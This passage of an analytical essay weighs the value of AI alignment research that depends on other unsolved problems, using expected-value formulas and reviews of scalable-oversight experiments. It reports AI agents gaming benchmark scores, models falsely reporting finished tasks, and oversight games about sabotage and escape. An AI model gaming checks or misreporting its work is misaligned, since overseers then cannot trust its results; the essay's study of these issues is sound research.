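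Most of the post is imaginary conversations, and Soares warns that he is paraphrasing and has probably got some of the proposals wrong. Only the section on Stuart Armstrong's work uses real quotations. One commenter thought that a critic should quote what people had published.

Several of the researchers Soares discusses replied in the comments. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that the work on truthful AI was never meant to solve the hard part. It might leave society better placed to deal with alignment, and it might bring in talented people who would learn something useful. He hadn't attacked the hard part directly because he couldn't yet see it clearly and thought an early attempt could easily miss the point. A researcher on eliciting latent knowledge called it one ingredient in getting the training reward right, not an answer to the sharp left turn. Both disagreed with Soares about which outcome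 their work should be judged by, so the outcome belongs at the top of the list.

Rohin Shah accepted that the plans he considers don't deal with a sharp left turn, but he thinks one is unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Someone who agrees with Ngo should keep the item on the list and mark it "strictly needed if capabilities jump suddenly".

### Dependencies outside the laboratory

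Even a complete technical solution has to be used in the systems that matter. A method like debate may need many debates to check one answer, and a developer in a hurry has to be willing to run them. The list should therefore include whether developers will adopt the method and what happens when many AI systems that use it interact.

Andrew Critch thinks alignment researchers neglect the second of these. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he described further work on learning human preferences, which includes work on reward models, as not particularly helpful for preventing human extinction. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) explains how extinction could come about without any single AI causing it. In its story, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind.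 The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, faster than boards or regulators can follow. They keep producing until they have used up things people need to live, such as drinking water and farmland. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition drives the outcome, regardless of who takes each step. He calls it "arguably necessary" both to give AI systems the right preferences and to reduce the competitive pressure.

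Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the AI systems in the story were simply misaligned. He argued that an AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would meet with the board and explain where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to check in less often, because the meetings slowed the company down and rivals had dropped theirs. Every board would wish the others would stop. Christiano sees an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want as a central example of misalignment.

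Part of this dispute is about what A includes. If solving alignment means building an AI that protects its owners' deeper interests even when they tell it to hurry, then A already covers much of what Critch would put under B.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how strong competition is. Christiano thought keeping people safe and comfortable could cost so little that companies which did so would lose ground very slowly. He estimated that someone who reinvested 95% of their income when the average was 99% would still have about half their original share of the economy after it had grown ten-thousandfold. Critch expected processes with simple aims, such as producing more, to cooperate easily across companies and crowd out those with more complicated human aims. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that an AI already aligned with its user could design cooperative AI.

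The disputed step would appear on a dependency list as "companies keep their alignment checks even when rivals drop them". Critch would mark it as needed. Christiano would probably mark it as helpful, since he agrees that better coordination makes aligned AI more likely, and Kosoy's argument implies that it is replaceable. A funder who can't decide among them should at least include the step.

### How a list goes wrong

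People tend to leave out steps that seem too obvious to write down. Suppose the research agent in the safety case takes 1,000 actions in a run, one in a thousand is bad, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. An average run contains one bad action, so 20 in a single run is practically impossible if they occur at random. But over 20 runs, the agent takes about 20 bad actions. The argument therefore depends on bad actions not adding up across runs, which is why the company resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues state this assumption and note that the agent might interfere with the reset.

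The assumption that honest answers lead to harmless behaviour is just as easy to miss. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life, which older safety-critical industries do examine.

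Buhl and colleagues have some good habits for catching omissions. They write down what could make the evidence worthless beside their claims, and they include a separate claim that they haven't missed any important way to fail. They also leave the evidence blank where they have only a hunch. Items marked as solved also need rechecking from time to time. An earlier version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate had an error in the definition of stability, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

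A list can also count one problem twice under different names. Armstrong's "value extrapolation" is the problem he used to call "model splintering". More often, the names differ because the problem comes up in two places. Debate training needs evidence that the AI isn't holding back, and high-stakes use needs evidence that it won't behave differently once deployed. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a method for finding situations in which an AI would behave badly might help with both. If two problems each have a 50% chance of being solved, the chance of solving both is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if the same discovery would solve both. The reverse mistake is to use one name for two problems, as when "scalable oversight" meant both scarce feedback and work too hard to judge.

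Treating a helpful addition as a strict requirement makes research look less promising than it is. Five independent steps with an 80% chance each have a 33% chance of all succeeding, but if only two of them are needed, the chance is 64%. It is easy to make this mistake with Soares's three conditions. They describe what interpretability would need to solve the hardest problem by itself, and he says that better tools would help even if they fell short. Prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments to produce useful answers, but not to avoid accepting false ones, because the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true.

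## Calculating the value of solving one of two needed problems

Someone who has listed all the dependencies still has to decide whether the work is worth its cost. That calculation requires the four payoffs, how much the work would raise the chance of solving A, how likely somebody is to solve B, and what else the money could fund.

### The formula

In the AI lie detector example, B is a way of repairing deceptive models. In the invented figures, the detector added 45 to the payoff with the repair method and 10 without it. Suppose a project would raise the chance of a working detector by 2 percentage points, and there is a 40% chance that somebody finds a repair method in time.

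The project matters only in the 2% of cases where it gives the world a detector it would otherwise have lacked. The average gain in those cases is 40% of 45 plus 60% of 10, which is 24. Multiplying that by 2% gives an expected value of 0.48 before costs. If the same money would have done 0.1 of good elsewhere, the net value is 0.38.

In general, the value of work on A is

D × [b × (v(AB) − v(B)) + (1 − b) × (v(A) − v(0))] − c

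- D is how much the work raises the probability that somebody solves A in time. If another team would probably build the same detector anyway, D is small.
- v(AB) − v(B) is what A adds in a world that has B. It is smaller than v(AB), because some of that payoff would have come from B alone.
- v(A) − v(0) is the stand-alone payoff.
- b is the probability that somebody solves B in time, in the cases where the work on A makes a difference.
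- c is the cost, measured as the good that the same money and people would do in their best alternative use.

The formula assumes that work on A doesn't change the chance of solving B. If it does, as work on RLHF may have done for scalable oversight, the evaluator should add the increase in that chance multiplied by the value of solving B.

### The break-even probability

Write s for v(AB) − v(B), the gain from A when B is available. If A does harm on its own, write d for the size of the harm, so that v(A) − v(0) equals −d. The work is worth doing if

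D × [b × s − (1 − b) × d] > c

Dividing both sides by D and then adding d gives b × (s + d) > c/D + d. The break-even probability, above which the work is worth its cost, is therefore

(c/D + d) / (s + d)

c/D is what a whole solution would cost at the project's rate. If 2 percentage points cost 0.1, all 100 would cost 5. This table gives the break-even probability when s is 100.

| Harm done by A alone (d) | c/D = 5 | c/D = 20 |
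| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 14% | 27% |
| 30 | 27% | 38% |
| 60 | 41% | 50% |

Low-cost, harmless work on A is worth doing even if B is unlikely to be solved. A harm of 30 raises the minimum b from 5% to 27%, a larger increase than quadrupling the cost would cause. If the harm equaled the benefit, b would have to exceed 50% even if the work cost nothing.

If A is useful on its own, d is negative. For the lie detector, d is −10, which outweighs a c/D of 5, so the project is worth funding even if nobody ever learns to repair deceptive models.

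### Easy worlds and hard worlds

An evaluator who puts experts' estimate of the probability that B will be solved straight into the formula can make the wrong decision. Work on A makes a difference only if A would otherwise go unsolved, which is more likely if alignment is hard, and in that case B is also less likely to be solved.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the easy one, A (without this work) and B each have an 80% chance of being solved. In the hard one, each has a 10% chance. Within each world the two outcomes are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the numbers come out like this:

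| | Easy world | Hard world | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Somebody solves B | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Nobody solves A without this work | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Nobody solves A without this work, but somebody solves B | 80 | 45 | 125 |

B's overall chance of being solved is 45%, but somebody solves B in only 125 of the 550 cases where the work on A could matter, so b is about 23%. If s is 100, c/D is 5 and d is 30, the break-even probability is 27%. The work therefore isn't worth doing, although using the overall 45% for b would make it look well worth doing.

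This calculation assumes that, where A would otherwise go unsolved, the project is equally likely to solve it in either world. Suppose instead that it would solve A in 10% of those cases in the easy world and only 2% in the hard world. It would then solve A in 10 easy cases and 9 hard ones. Somebody solves B in about 8.9 of those 19 cases, so b rises to 47% and the project is worth funding again. The evaluator therefore has to estimate where this project would succeed, as well as where A would otherwise go unsolved.

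The two worlds are invented, but shared difficulty is a well-known problem in software. Programs written by separate teams don't fail independently, so a vote among them is less reliable than engineers once hoped. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises why this happens. Some inputs are hard for everyone, even when people write the programs separately. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment on this problem with AI coding agents in place of students. They ran 48 programs written to the same specification on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 115. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

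Alignment methods have shared difficulties too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. By their assessment, which they call exploratory, RLHF and debate share four:

- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave in many others.
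- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over in dangerous ways.

If the third of these holds, for instance, reward modelling and one of the main proposals for scalable oversight are both in trouble.

Dung and Mai consider safety methods that back each other up, where shared failures are harmful. When A and B are both needed, the link between them makes joint success more likely but extra work on A less valuable, because B tends to be solved in cases where A would have been solved anyway. In the example, both are solved in 32.5% of cases without extra work, compared with about 20% if each had an independent 45% chance.

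### Whether to work on A or B

If a payoff requires solving both problem A and problem B, and the two outcomes are independent, the chance of a payoff is A's probability of being solved multiplied by B's. Raising A's probability by one percentage point therefore raises the chance of a payoff by one percentage point times B's probability, and raising B's by one point raises it by one point times A's.

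Suppose A has a 60% chance of being solved and B has a 20% chance. Raising A's chance by one point adds 0.2 points to the chance of solving both, while raising B's by one point adds 0.6. Work on B is therefore the better use of resources unless raising its chance by a point takes more than three times as much as raising A's. It may well take that much, since B's chance is probably low because B is hard. Equivalently, equal proportional improvements are worth the same, so raising B from 20% to 22% does as much good as raising A from 60% to 66%.

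Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the same rectangle for the long-term future. One side is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and the other is how good the future would be without one. Reducing the risk of takeover is worth more if that future would be better, so people working on that risk should also care about how good the future would be.

Reliability engineers usually measure this with Birnbaum importance, which is how much a system's reliability rises as one part's does. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) gives the example of three parts with reliabilities of 95%, 99% and 96%. If the system needs all three, improving the 95% part by one percentage point helps most, raising the system's reliability by 0.95 points, and improving the 99% part by the same amount helps least, raising it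 by 0.91. If any one part is enough, the order reverses, and improving the most reliable part helps most. So a funder who mistakes two substitutes for complements could support the wrong one.

*On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) includes an expression for how one part's reliability changes another part's importance. The expression has the same four terms, with the same signs, as the test for complements, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(0).

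The simple rule needs adjusting if the problems share difficulties or have payoffs of their own. In the example of the two worlds, each problem has a 45% chance of being solved, but raising either chance by one percentage point raises the chance of solving both by only 0.23 points. If solving B is useful alone, the value of work on B also includes that benefit.

### When A depends on several problems

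The safety case for debate needed solutions to at least three other problems. The formula still works if b stands for the chance that people solve all the other problems A strictly needs solved. If there are five such problems, each with an independent 70% chance of being solved, b is about 17%. That is above the 5% break-even probability for harmless work but below the 27% for work with a d of 30.

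Problems that are helpful but not needed are harder to include, because the payoff then depends on exactly which ones people have solved. With A and five others, there are 64 possible combinations of solved and unsolved problems. It is usually more sensible to group these combinations into a few outcomes than to invent a payoff for each.

Some people distrust estimates made by multiplying chances. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two was 74% on prediction markets, compared with 25% from multiplying. Yudkowsky's main point is that the chance given to each stage should assume success at every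 earlier stage. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster originally thought.

He also warns that people overlook alternative routes and avoid high probabilities. An evaluator who never gives a step more than an 85% chance can't give ten steps more than a 20% chance of all succeeding, even if each step's true chance is 97%, which makes the true overall chance 74%.

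Some readers objected to calling this a fallacy. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time. Another worried more about overconfidence in flimsy models. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if they are conditional, so the practical question is how much the conditions change them.

Correlations between problems can greatly change the chance of solving all of them. Suppose each of five problems independently has a 95% chance of being solved in an easy world and a 45% chance in an equally likely hard one. Each has a 70% chance overall, but solving the first is evidence of being in the easy world, and by the time people have solved four, the fifth has a 93% chance. The chance of solving all five is about 40%, compared with 17% if the problems were uncorrelated.

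That is still not b, because the work on A matters only if A would otherwise fail. If A has the same chances as each of the others, its failure makes the hard world 92% likely, and the chance of solving all five falls to 8%. Correcting only the mistake that Yudkowsky describes would replace an estimate that was too high with a much less accurate one.

### Planning as if somebody will solve B

Yudkowsky's April 2022 post on "death with dignity" argues against assuming, when b is very low, that somebody will solve B just because everything is lost otherwise. He thought people would make such assumptions so that their plans looked workable, and that they would rarely stop at one, assuming away each new unpleasant fact they met. Three independent assumptions with a 30% chance each leave less than a 3% chance that the plan applies to the real world. He added that desperate schemes often do harm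 and take resources from more realistic work.

The title of Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win. Ladish agrees about comfortable assumptions but distinguishes them from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks starting on one of them is legitimate even if the others probably won't happen in time.

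We can check Ladish's distinction with numbers. Suppose B has a 10% chance of being solved and a funder is choosing among three projects that cost the same.

| Project | Payoff if somebody solves B | Payoff if nobody does | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious work that needs B | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Modest work that needs B | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Work that doesn't need B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

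Assuming that somebody will solve B doesn't change the comparison between the two projects that need it, since the ambitious one is five times better either way. But the assumption makes the ambitious project look five times better than the one that doesn't need B, when it is really half as good. So the reasoning is valid only if every project worth considering would achieve nothing without B.

People are rarely in a position to know that. Commenters on Ladish's post pointed out that a card player can often work out every card that would win, but nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could go well. One added that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Ignoring the chance of failure is also harder to justify when failure does damage. If s is 100, c/D is 5 and d is 30, assuming success gives a net value of 95 per whole solution. With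 a realistic b of 10%, the net value is −22.

A better argument for concentrating on some situations is that work can't help where things would go well anyway. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that humanity probably survives if developers can see problems and fix them by trial and error, so people who want to reduce the risk should generally focus on worlds where trial and error fails. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* similarly argues that researchers whose work matters only in certain worlds should think about those worlds explicitly, not just treat the condition as "a haircut" on the work's value.

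The conditional b already reflects this advice, since it leaves out the cases where others solve A. But the work must also be able to succeed in the situation. In the example where the project rescued 10 easy cases and 9 hard ones, somebody solved B in 8 of the easy cases and about 1 of the hard ones. If there is a benefit only when both problems are solved, about 90% of it comes from the easy world, even though that world contains fewer than a fifth of A's failures. It would therefore be a mistake to concentrate on the hard world just because A usually fails there.

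Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists two opposing rules of thumb. People who think catastrophe is unlikely have a reason to focus on the unusually dangerous scenarios, here those where very capable AI arrives soon, while people who think it is very likely have a reason to focus on later arrival, where the chance of success is higher. Delaney notes that in theory one should weight the impact in each scenario by its likelihood.

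*Timelines to what*, for example, counts work in scenarios before 2029 as three times as effective as work in 2029–2036 scenarios, and work in scenarios after 2036 as a third as effective, though it warns that these numbers could be totally wrong. If the three periods had probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, their shares of the total importance would be 50%, 42% and 8%, so the earliest period would get the most attention even though it is the least likely.

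### Which inputs change the decision

Most of these numbers will be rough guesses, so an evaluator should find out which ones matter. Suppose b is 23%, d is 10, s is 100 and c/D is 5. The net value is then about 10 per whole solution, so the work is worth doing. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time to a less favourable value.

| Input | Starting value | Less favourable value | New net value per whole solution | Where the decision changes |
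| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of B (b) | 23% | 10% | −4 | Below 14% |
| Harm done by A alone (d) | 10 | 30 | −5 | Above 23 |
| Gain from A when B is available (s) | 100 | 70 | +3 | Below 55 |
| Cost of a whole solution (c/D) | 5 | 10 | +5 | Above 15 |

The project is still worth funding if its cost doubles or its gain falls by 30%. A lower b or a higher d can reverse the decision, and both are hard to estimate, so more research on them would be more useful here than a more precise budget.

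Changing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. Setting b to 18%, d to 15 or s to 80 would not reverse the decision by itself, but making all three changes together gives a net value of about −3.

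## Estimating whether the other problem will be solved in time

In the last example, a project was worth funding if b was 23% but not if it was 10%. Nobody can measure b, the probability that somebody solves B in time in the cases where work on A makes a difference. But an evaluator can estimate it by defining what would count as solving B, judging when the deadline might fall, looking at who is working on B and how fast they are progressing, and then correcting for difficulties that A and B share. Scalable oversight is a good problem to try this on, because researchers ran several informative experiments on it in 2026 and AI systems have begun to do alignment research themselves.

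### What counts as solved

People use "scalable oversight" to mean both helping someone check a summary of a long report and helping humanity check the plans of an AI far smarter than any human. Someone could solve the first problem next year and still be far from solving the second, so an estimate of b is meaningless until the evaluator has specified which problem it refers to.

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for a fairly modest target, which is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. That AI can then help with everything harder, so people don't have to judge the work of superintelligent AI by themselves. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the job into small tasks and listened to AI systems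 debate it. String theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. But they are much better placed to judge work at their own level, and the target requires little more than that.

The definition also has to fit what A requires. A safety review before a release involves a few judgements, and experts can spend weeks on each, whereas training a reward model takes thousands of judgements. A method that took a panel of experts a month per answer might therefore solve B for the review but be too slow for reward modelling.

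A workable definition could be that reward modelling is solved in time if, before the deadline, the developers of the most capable AI train it on judgements that stay accurate even when the AI is somewhat better at alignment research than its supervisors. People might still disagree about whether this had happened, but they would at least be judging the same outcome.

### Spreading out the deadline

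The deadline is the date after which a solution comes too late to affect the AI systems that matter. Experts disagree even about the size of the risk behind this deadline. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks people would lose control of superintelligent AI by default, with Yann LeCun, who considers the risk negligible, and Dario Amodei, who has put it at 10% to 20%. Picking a single year would hide this uncertainty, so it is better to estimate how likely the deadline is to fall in each of several periods, and then, for each period, the chance that B is solved in time.

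The numbers in this table are invented. The probabilities and the shares in the last column come from the earlier example based on *Timelines to what*, in which work counts for more if the deadline is early.

| Deadline | Probability | Chance that somebody solves B by then | Share of the cases where work on A matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2029–2036 | 50% | 30% | 42% |
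| After 2036 | 30% | 50% | 8% |

B's average chance of being solved in time is 32% when weighted by the plain probabilities, but 22% when weighted by the shares in the last column. The second figure is lower because work on A matters most when the deadline is early, and an early deadline leaves little time for B. A project that breaks even at 27% is therefore not worth funding, though it would look worth funding if we used the plain average.

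The rows of this table differ in more than calendar time. A deadline before 2029 would probably mean that AI had improved very quickly, and quickly improving AI can also speed up research on B. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research as well as top experts, so such help would probably be available for some period before the deadline. A few months of it might produce more research than the previous ten years. Whether this should raise the 10% in the top row depends on how long the period lasts and whether anyone can tell if the research is right.

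### The oversight experiments

Scalable oversight is unlikely to fail for lack of effort. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic's fellowship programme, the UK's AI Security Institute, several universities and at least one very small research group all published work on it or on closely related problems. But Bowkis and colleagues wrote in May that considerable effort had produced minimal progress on training AI to do research tasks that people are bad at judging.

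Knowing how oversight changes as AI improves helps turn progress into a probability. Engels and colleagues measured this with games in which one model, the "Guard", oversees another, the "Houdini", which tries to get around it. They gave each model a chess-style rating in each role and compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

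| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far ahead of the rest until one remembers that a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

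These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose the game favours overseers, so that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. Against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability, the Guard wins half the time. If it instead oversees a model 200 points stronger, which then oversees the Houdini, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance falls slightly to 56%, because there is one more step that can fail. If the game is evenly balanced, direct oversight across the same 400-point gap works 9% of the time, and adding a step reduces this to 6%. Small steps therefore help only if overseers already have a good advantage over opponents of their own ability.

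The trends differed between games. In one set of debates, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, which favors oversight. In backdoor code, capability helped the saboteur more than the reviewer, though mainly because more capable models wrote working sabotage more often, not because they hid it better. The models were also playing roles assigned in prompts, and all date from early 2025 or before. The 400-point figures are best used as a reminder that oversight which works for one generation of AI may fail for the next.

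For reward modelling, it matters most whether a judge stays accurate while an AI trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a model on competition maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the judge was being fooled. When the judge worked alone, its scores rose while the proportion of correct answers fell, much as in the Atari experiment with the frozen reward model. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked each solution before the judge decided.

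Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy with debate staying near its peak through many further training steps. On a task with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't collapse when they train past that point.

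Early attempts failed because the judge was biased towards length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer fixed this, although some good objections need more room. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless researchers restrict the players. They mention a similar experiment by another group, on easier maths problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The first experiment is therefore one good demonstration that oversight can survive training, though the second shows how it can go wrong.

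A critic is also useful only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure, and made no difference in the other two. In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this explanation could easily be wrong. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit, which suggests that one good critique may be enough.

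People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one. Pooling several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

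These are real gains, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a reward model trained on such judgements would learn from many mistakes. When the researchers asked about a related point that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI judges, which started with much higher accuracy, had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

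Another protocol may work better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has the AI systems work together to find the exact point on which they disagree, instead of trying to beat each other. Non-expert models judged correctly 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with standard debate. A gain this large from a change of format is a reason to think that researchers haven't run out of easy improvements.

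### From known answers to unknown ones

All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew, because they needed the answers to measure accuracy. Scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. How far the results carry over to such questions is probably the biggest uncertainty in b.

Training in Kenton and colleagues' experiment never used the answer key, which gives some reason for optimism. The judge had only the arguments to go on, as it would on a task without known answers. But the researchers could use the key to check whether a design worked, and someone choosing a word limit for critiques of alignment research could not. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic beats the judge before relying on it, but that test also needs known answers. They say it is an open question whether their findings hold where no program can check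 the result.

The tasks also differ in how well a judge can check a critic's claims. A judge can check the claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through that input. There may be no such check for the claim that an experiment on a small model is irrelevant to a large one, and experts may still disagree after hearing both sides in full.

Success on maths can be weak evidence that an oversight method will work on hard alignment research. Suppose an evaluator gives a method a 20% chance of working on that research. A method that will work has a 90% chance of passing a maths test, and one that won't has a 60% chance. Passing the test then raises the 20% to only 27%, because many methods that would fail on research also pass. A test passed by 80% of the methods that will work and 20% of those that won't would raise it to 50%.

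Bowkis and colleagues suggest two such tests. In one, non-experts act as judges on questions that experts can answer and they can't. The other uses finished research projects that are too recent to be in the AI's training data. The AI could continue a project from its early notes, and people could compare its conclusions with what the project found. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2024 talk, describes a method that doesn't need the right answer. Researchers insert a flaw into a piece of work and see whether the overseer prefers the original. But inserting flaws that resemble natural ones is hard, and the result was inconclusive when people used critics trained this way to find bugs in code. An evaluator should raise b much more for a success on one of these tests than for another success on maths.

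### When AI does the research

In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. People or computers can check a proof line by line, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Parts of scalable oversight also rest on proofs. The results on which debate protocols protect against false arguments are theorems, and AI might well find better ones. This is a good reason to raise the estimate for the mathematical items on B's list of dependencies, but a much weaker reason to raise it for an item like "human judges don't share a bias", which can't be established by proof alone.

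Some research falls between proofs and pure judgement because its results can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a version of the experiment in which a strong model learns from a weak model's imperfect labels. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The AI team took five more days, spent about $18,000 and closed 97%.

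The AI team's best method also worked on new tasks, closing 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. Its second-best method worked in maths but made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system. The AIs also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to pick that answer. The task was about scalable oversight, so a score obtained this way would mislead anyone who looked only at the score.

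By August the methods were more general. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. The agents could propose any training method that didn't copy from a stronger model. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

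Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The AI teams overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the people couldn't. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to their results.

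In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, it brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is the closest anyone has come to showing AI aligning its successor, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit score, and the audit covered only the ten known problems.

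Across the main experiments, a monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid being caught. They also warn that alignment could fall behind capabilities even if both are automated. Each of their experiments trained a model for about 30 minutes, but some dangerous behaviour might appear only in tasks that take an AI days, and fixes for it would be slow to test.

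### The circle

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with good tests, and they name scalable oversight as an example of the harder problems that lack them. Here the argument that AI will solve B starts to become circular. If people can't tell good research on scalable oversight from bad, they can't safely rely on AI to produce it. They would first need a way to judge research that they can't judge unaided, which is what scalable oversight is supposed to provide.

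Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at breaking the circle. He distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Science has a good record of evaluating empirical work, while philosophy and futurism have a poor record of evaluating conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building a safe expert-level AI researcher takes mostly empirical work and no major conceptual advance that experiments couldn't test.

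People could therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to improve their methods for judging the conceptual work. Thousands of AIs could run experiments on oversight protocols, on how behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and on tools for examining a model's internals. People would keep checking the results, and would give AI more of the conceptual work only as these methods proved reliable. They could also judge whether the AI doing the research is trustworthy, much as they might trust a careful colleague on a point they can't check themselves.

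Carlsmith adds that drug companies and software firms also need to judge AI's work, so a lot of money will go into the problem whatever alignment researchers do. But he worries that the money might come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly.

The main objection is that empirical research requires more judgement than this argument assumes. Two laboratories can try to measure the same thing and keep getting different answers because one of them is measuring something else. Running more experiments won't show which one. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about automated tests for misbehaviour, where someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the situation and interpret what the AI did. They give the example of an AI doing research that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the model being tested might read. A human researcher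 probably wouldn't do that, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

It is also easier to check an objection than to check that there are none. A person can examine a flaw that an AI reviewer finds in a safety argument, but learns very little from a review that finds nothing unless they already know how often the reviewer misses flaws. Test results for current models aren't reassuring. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time.

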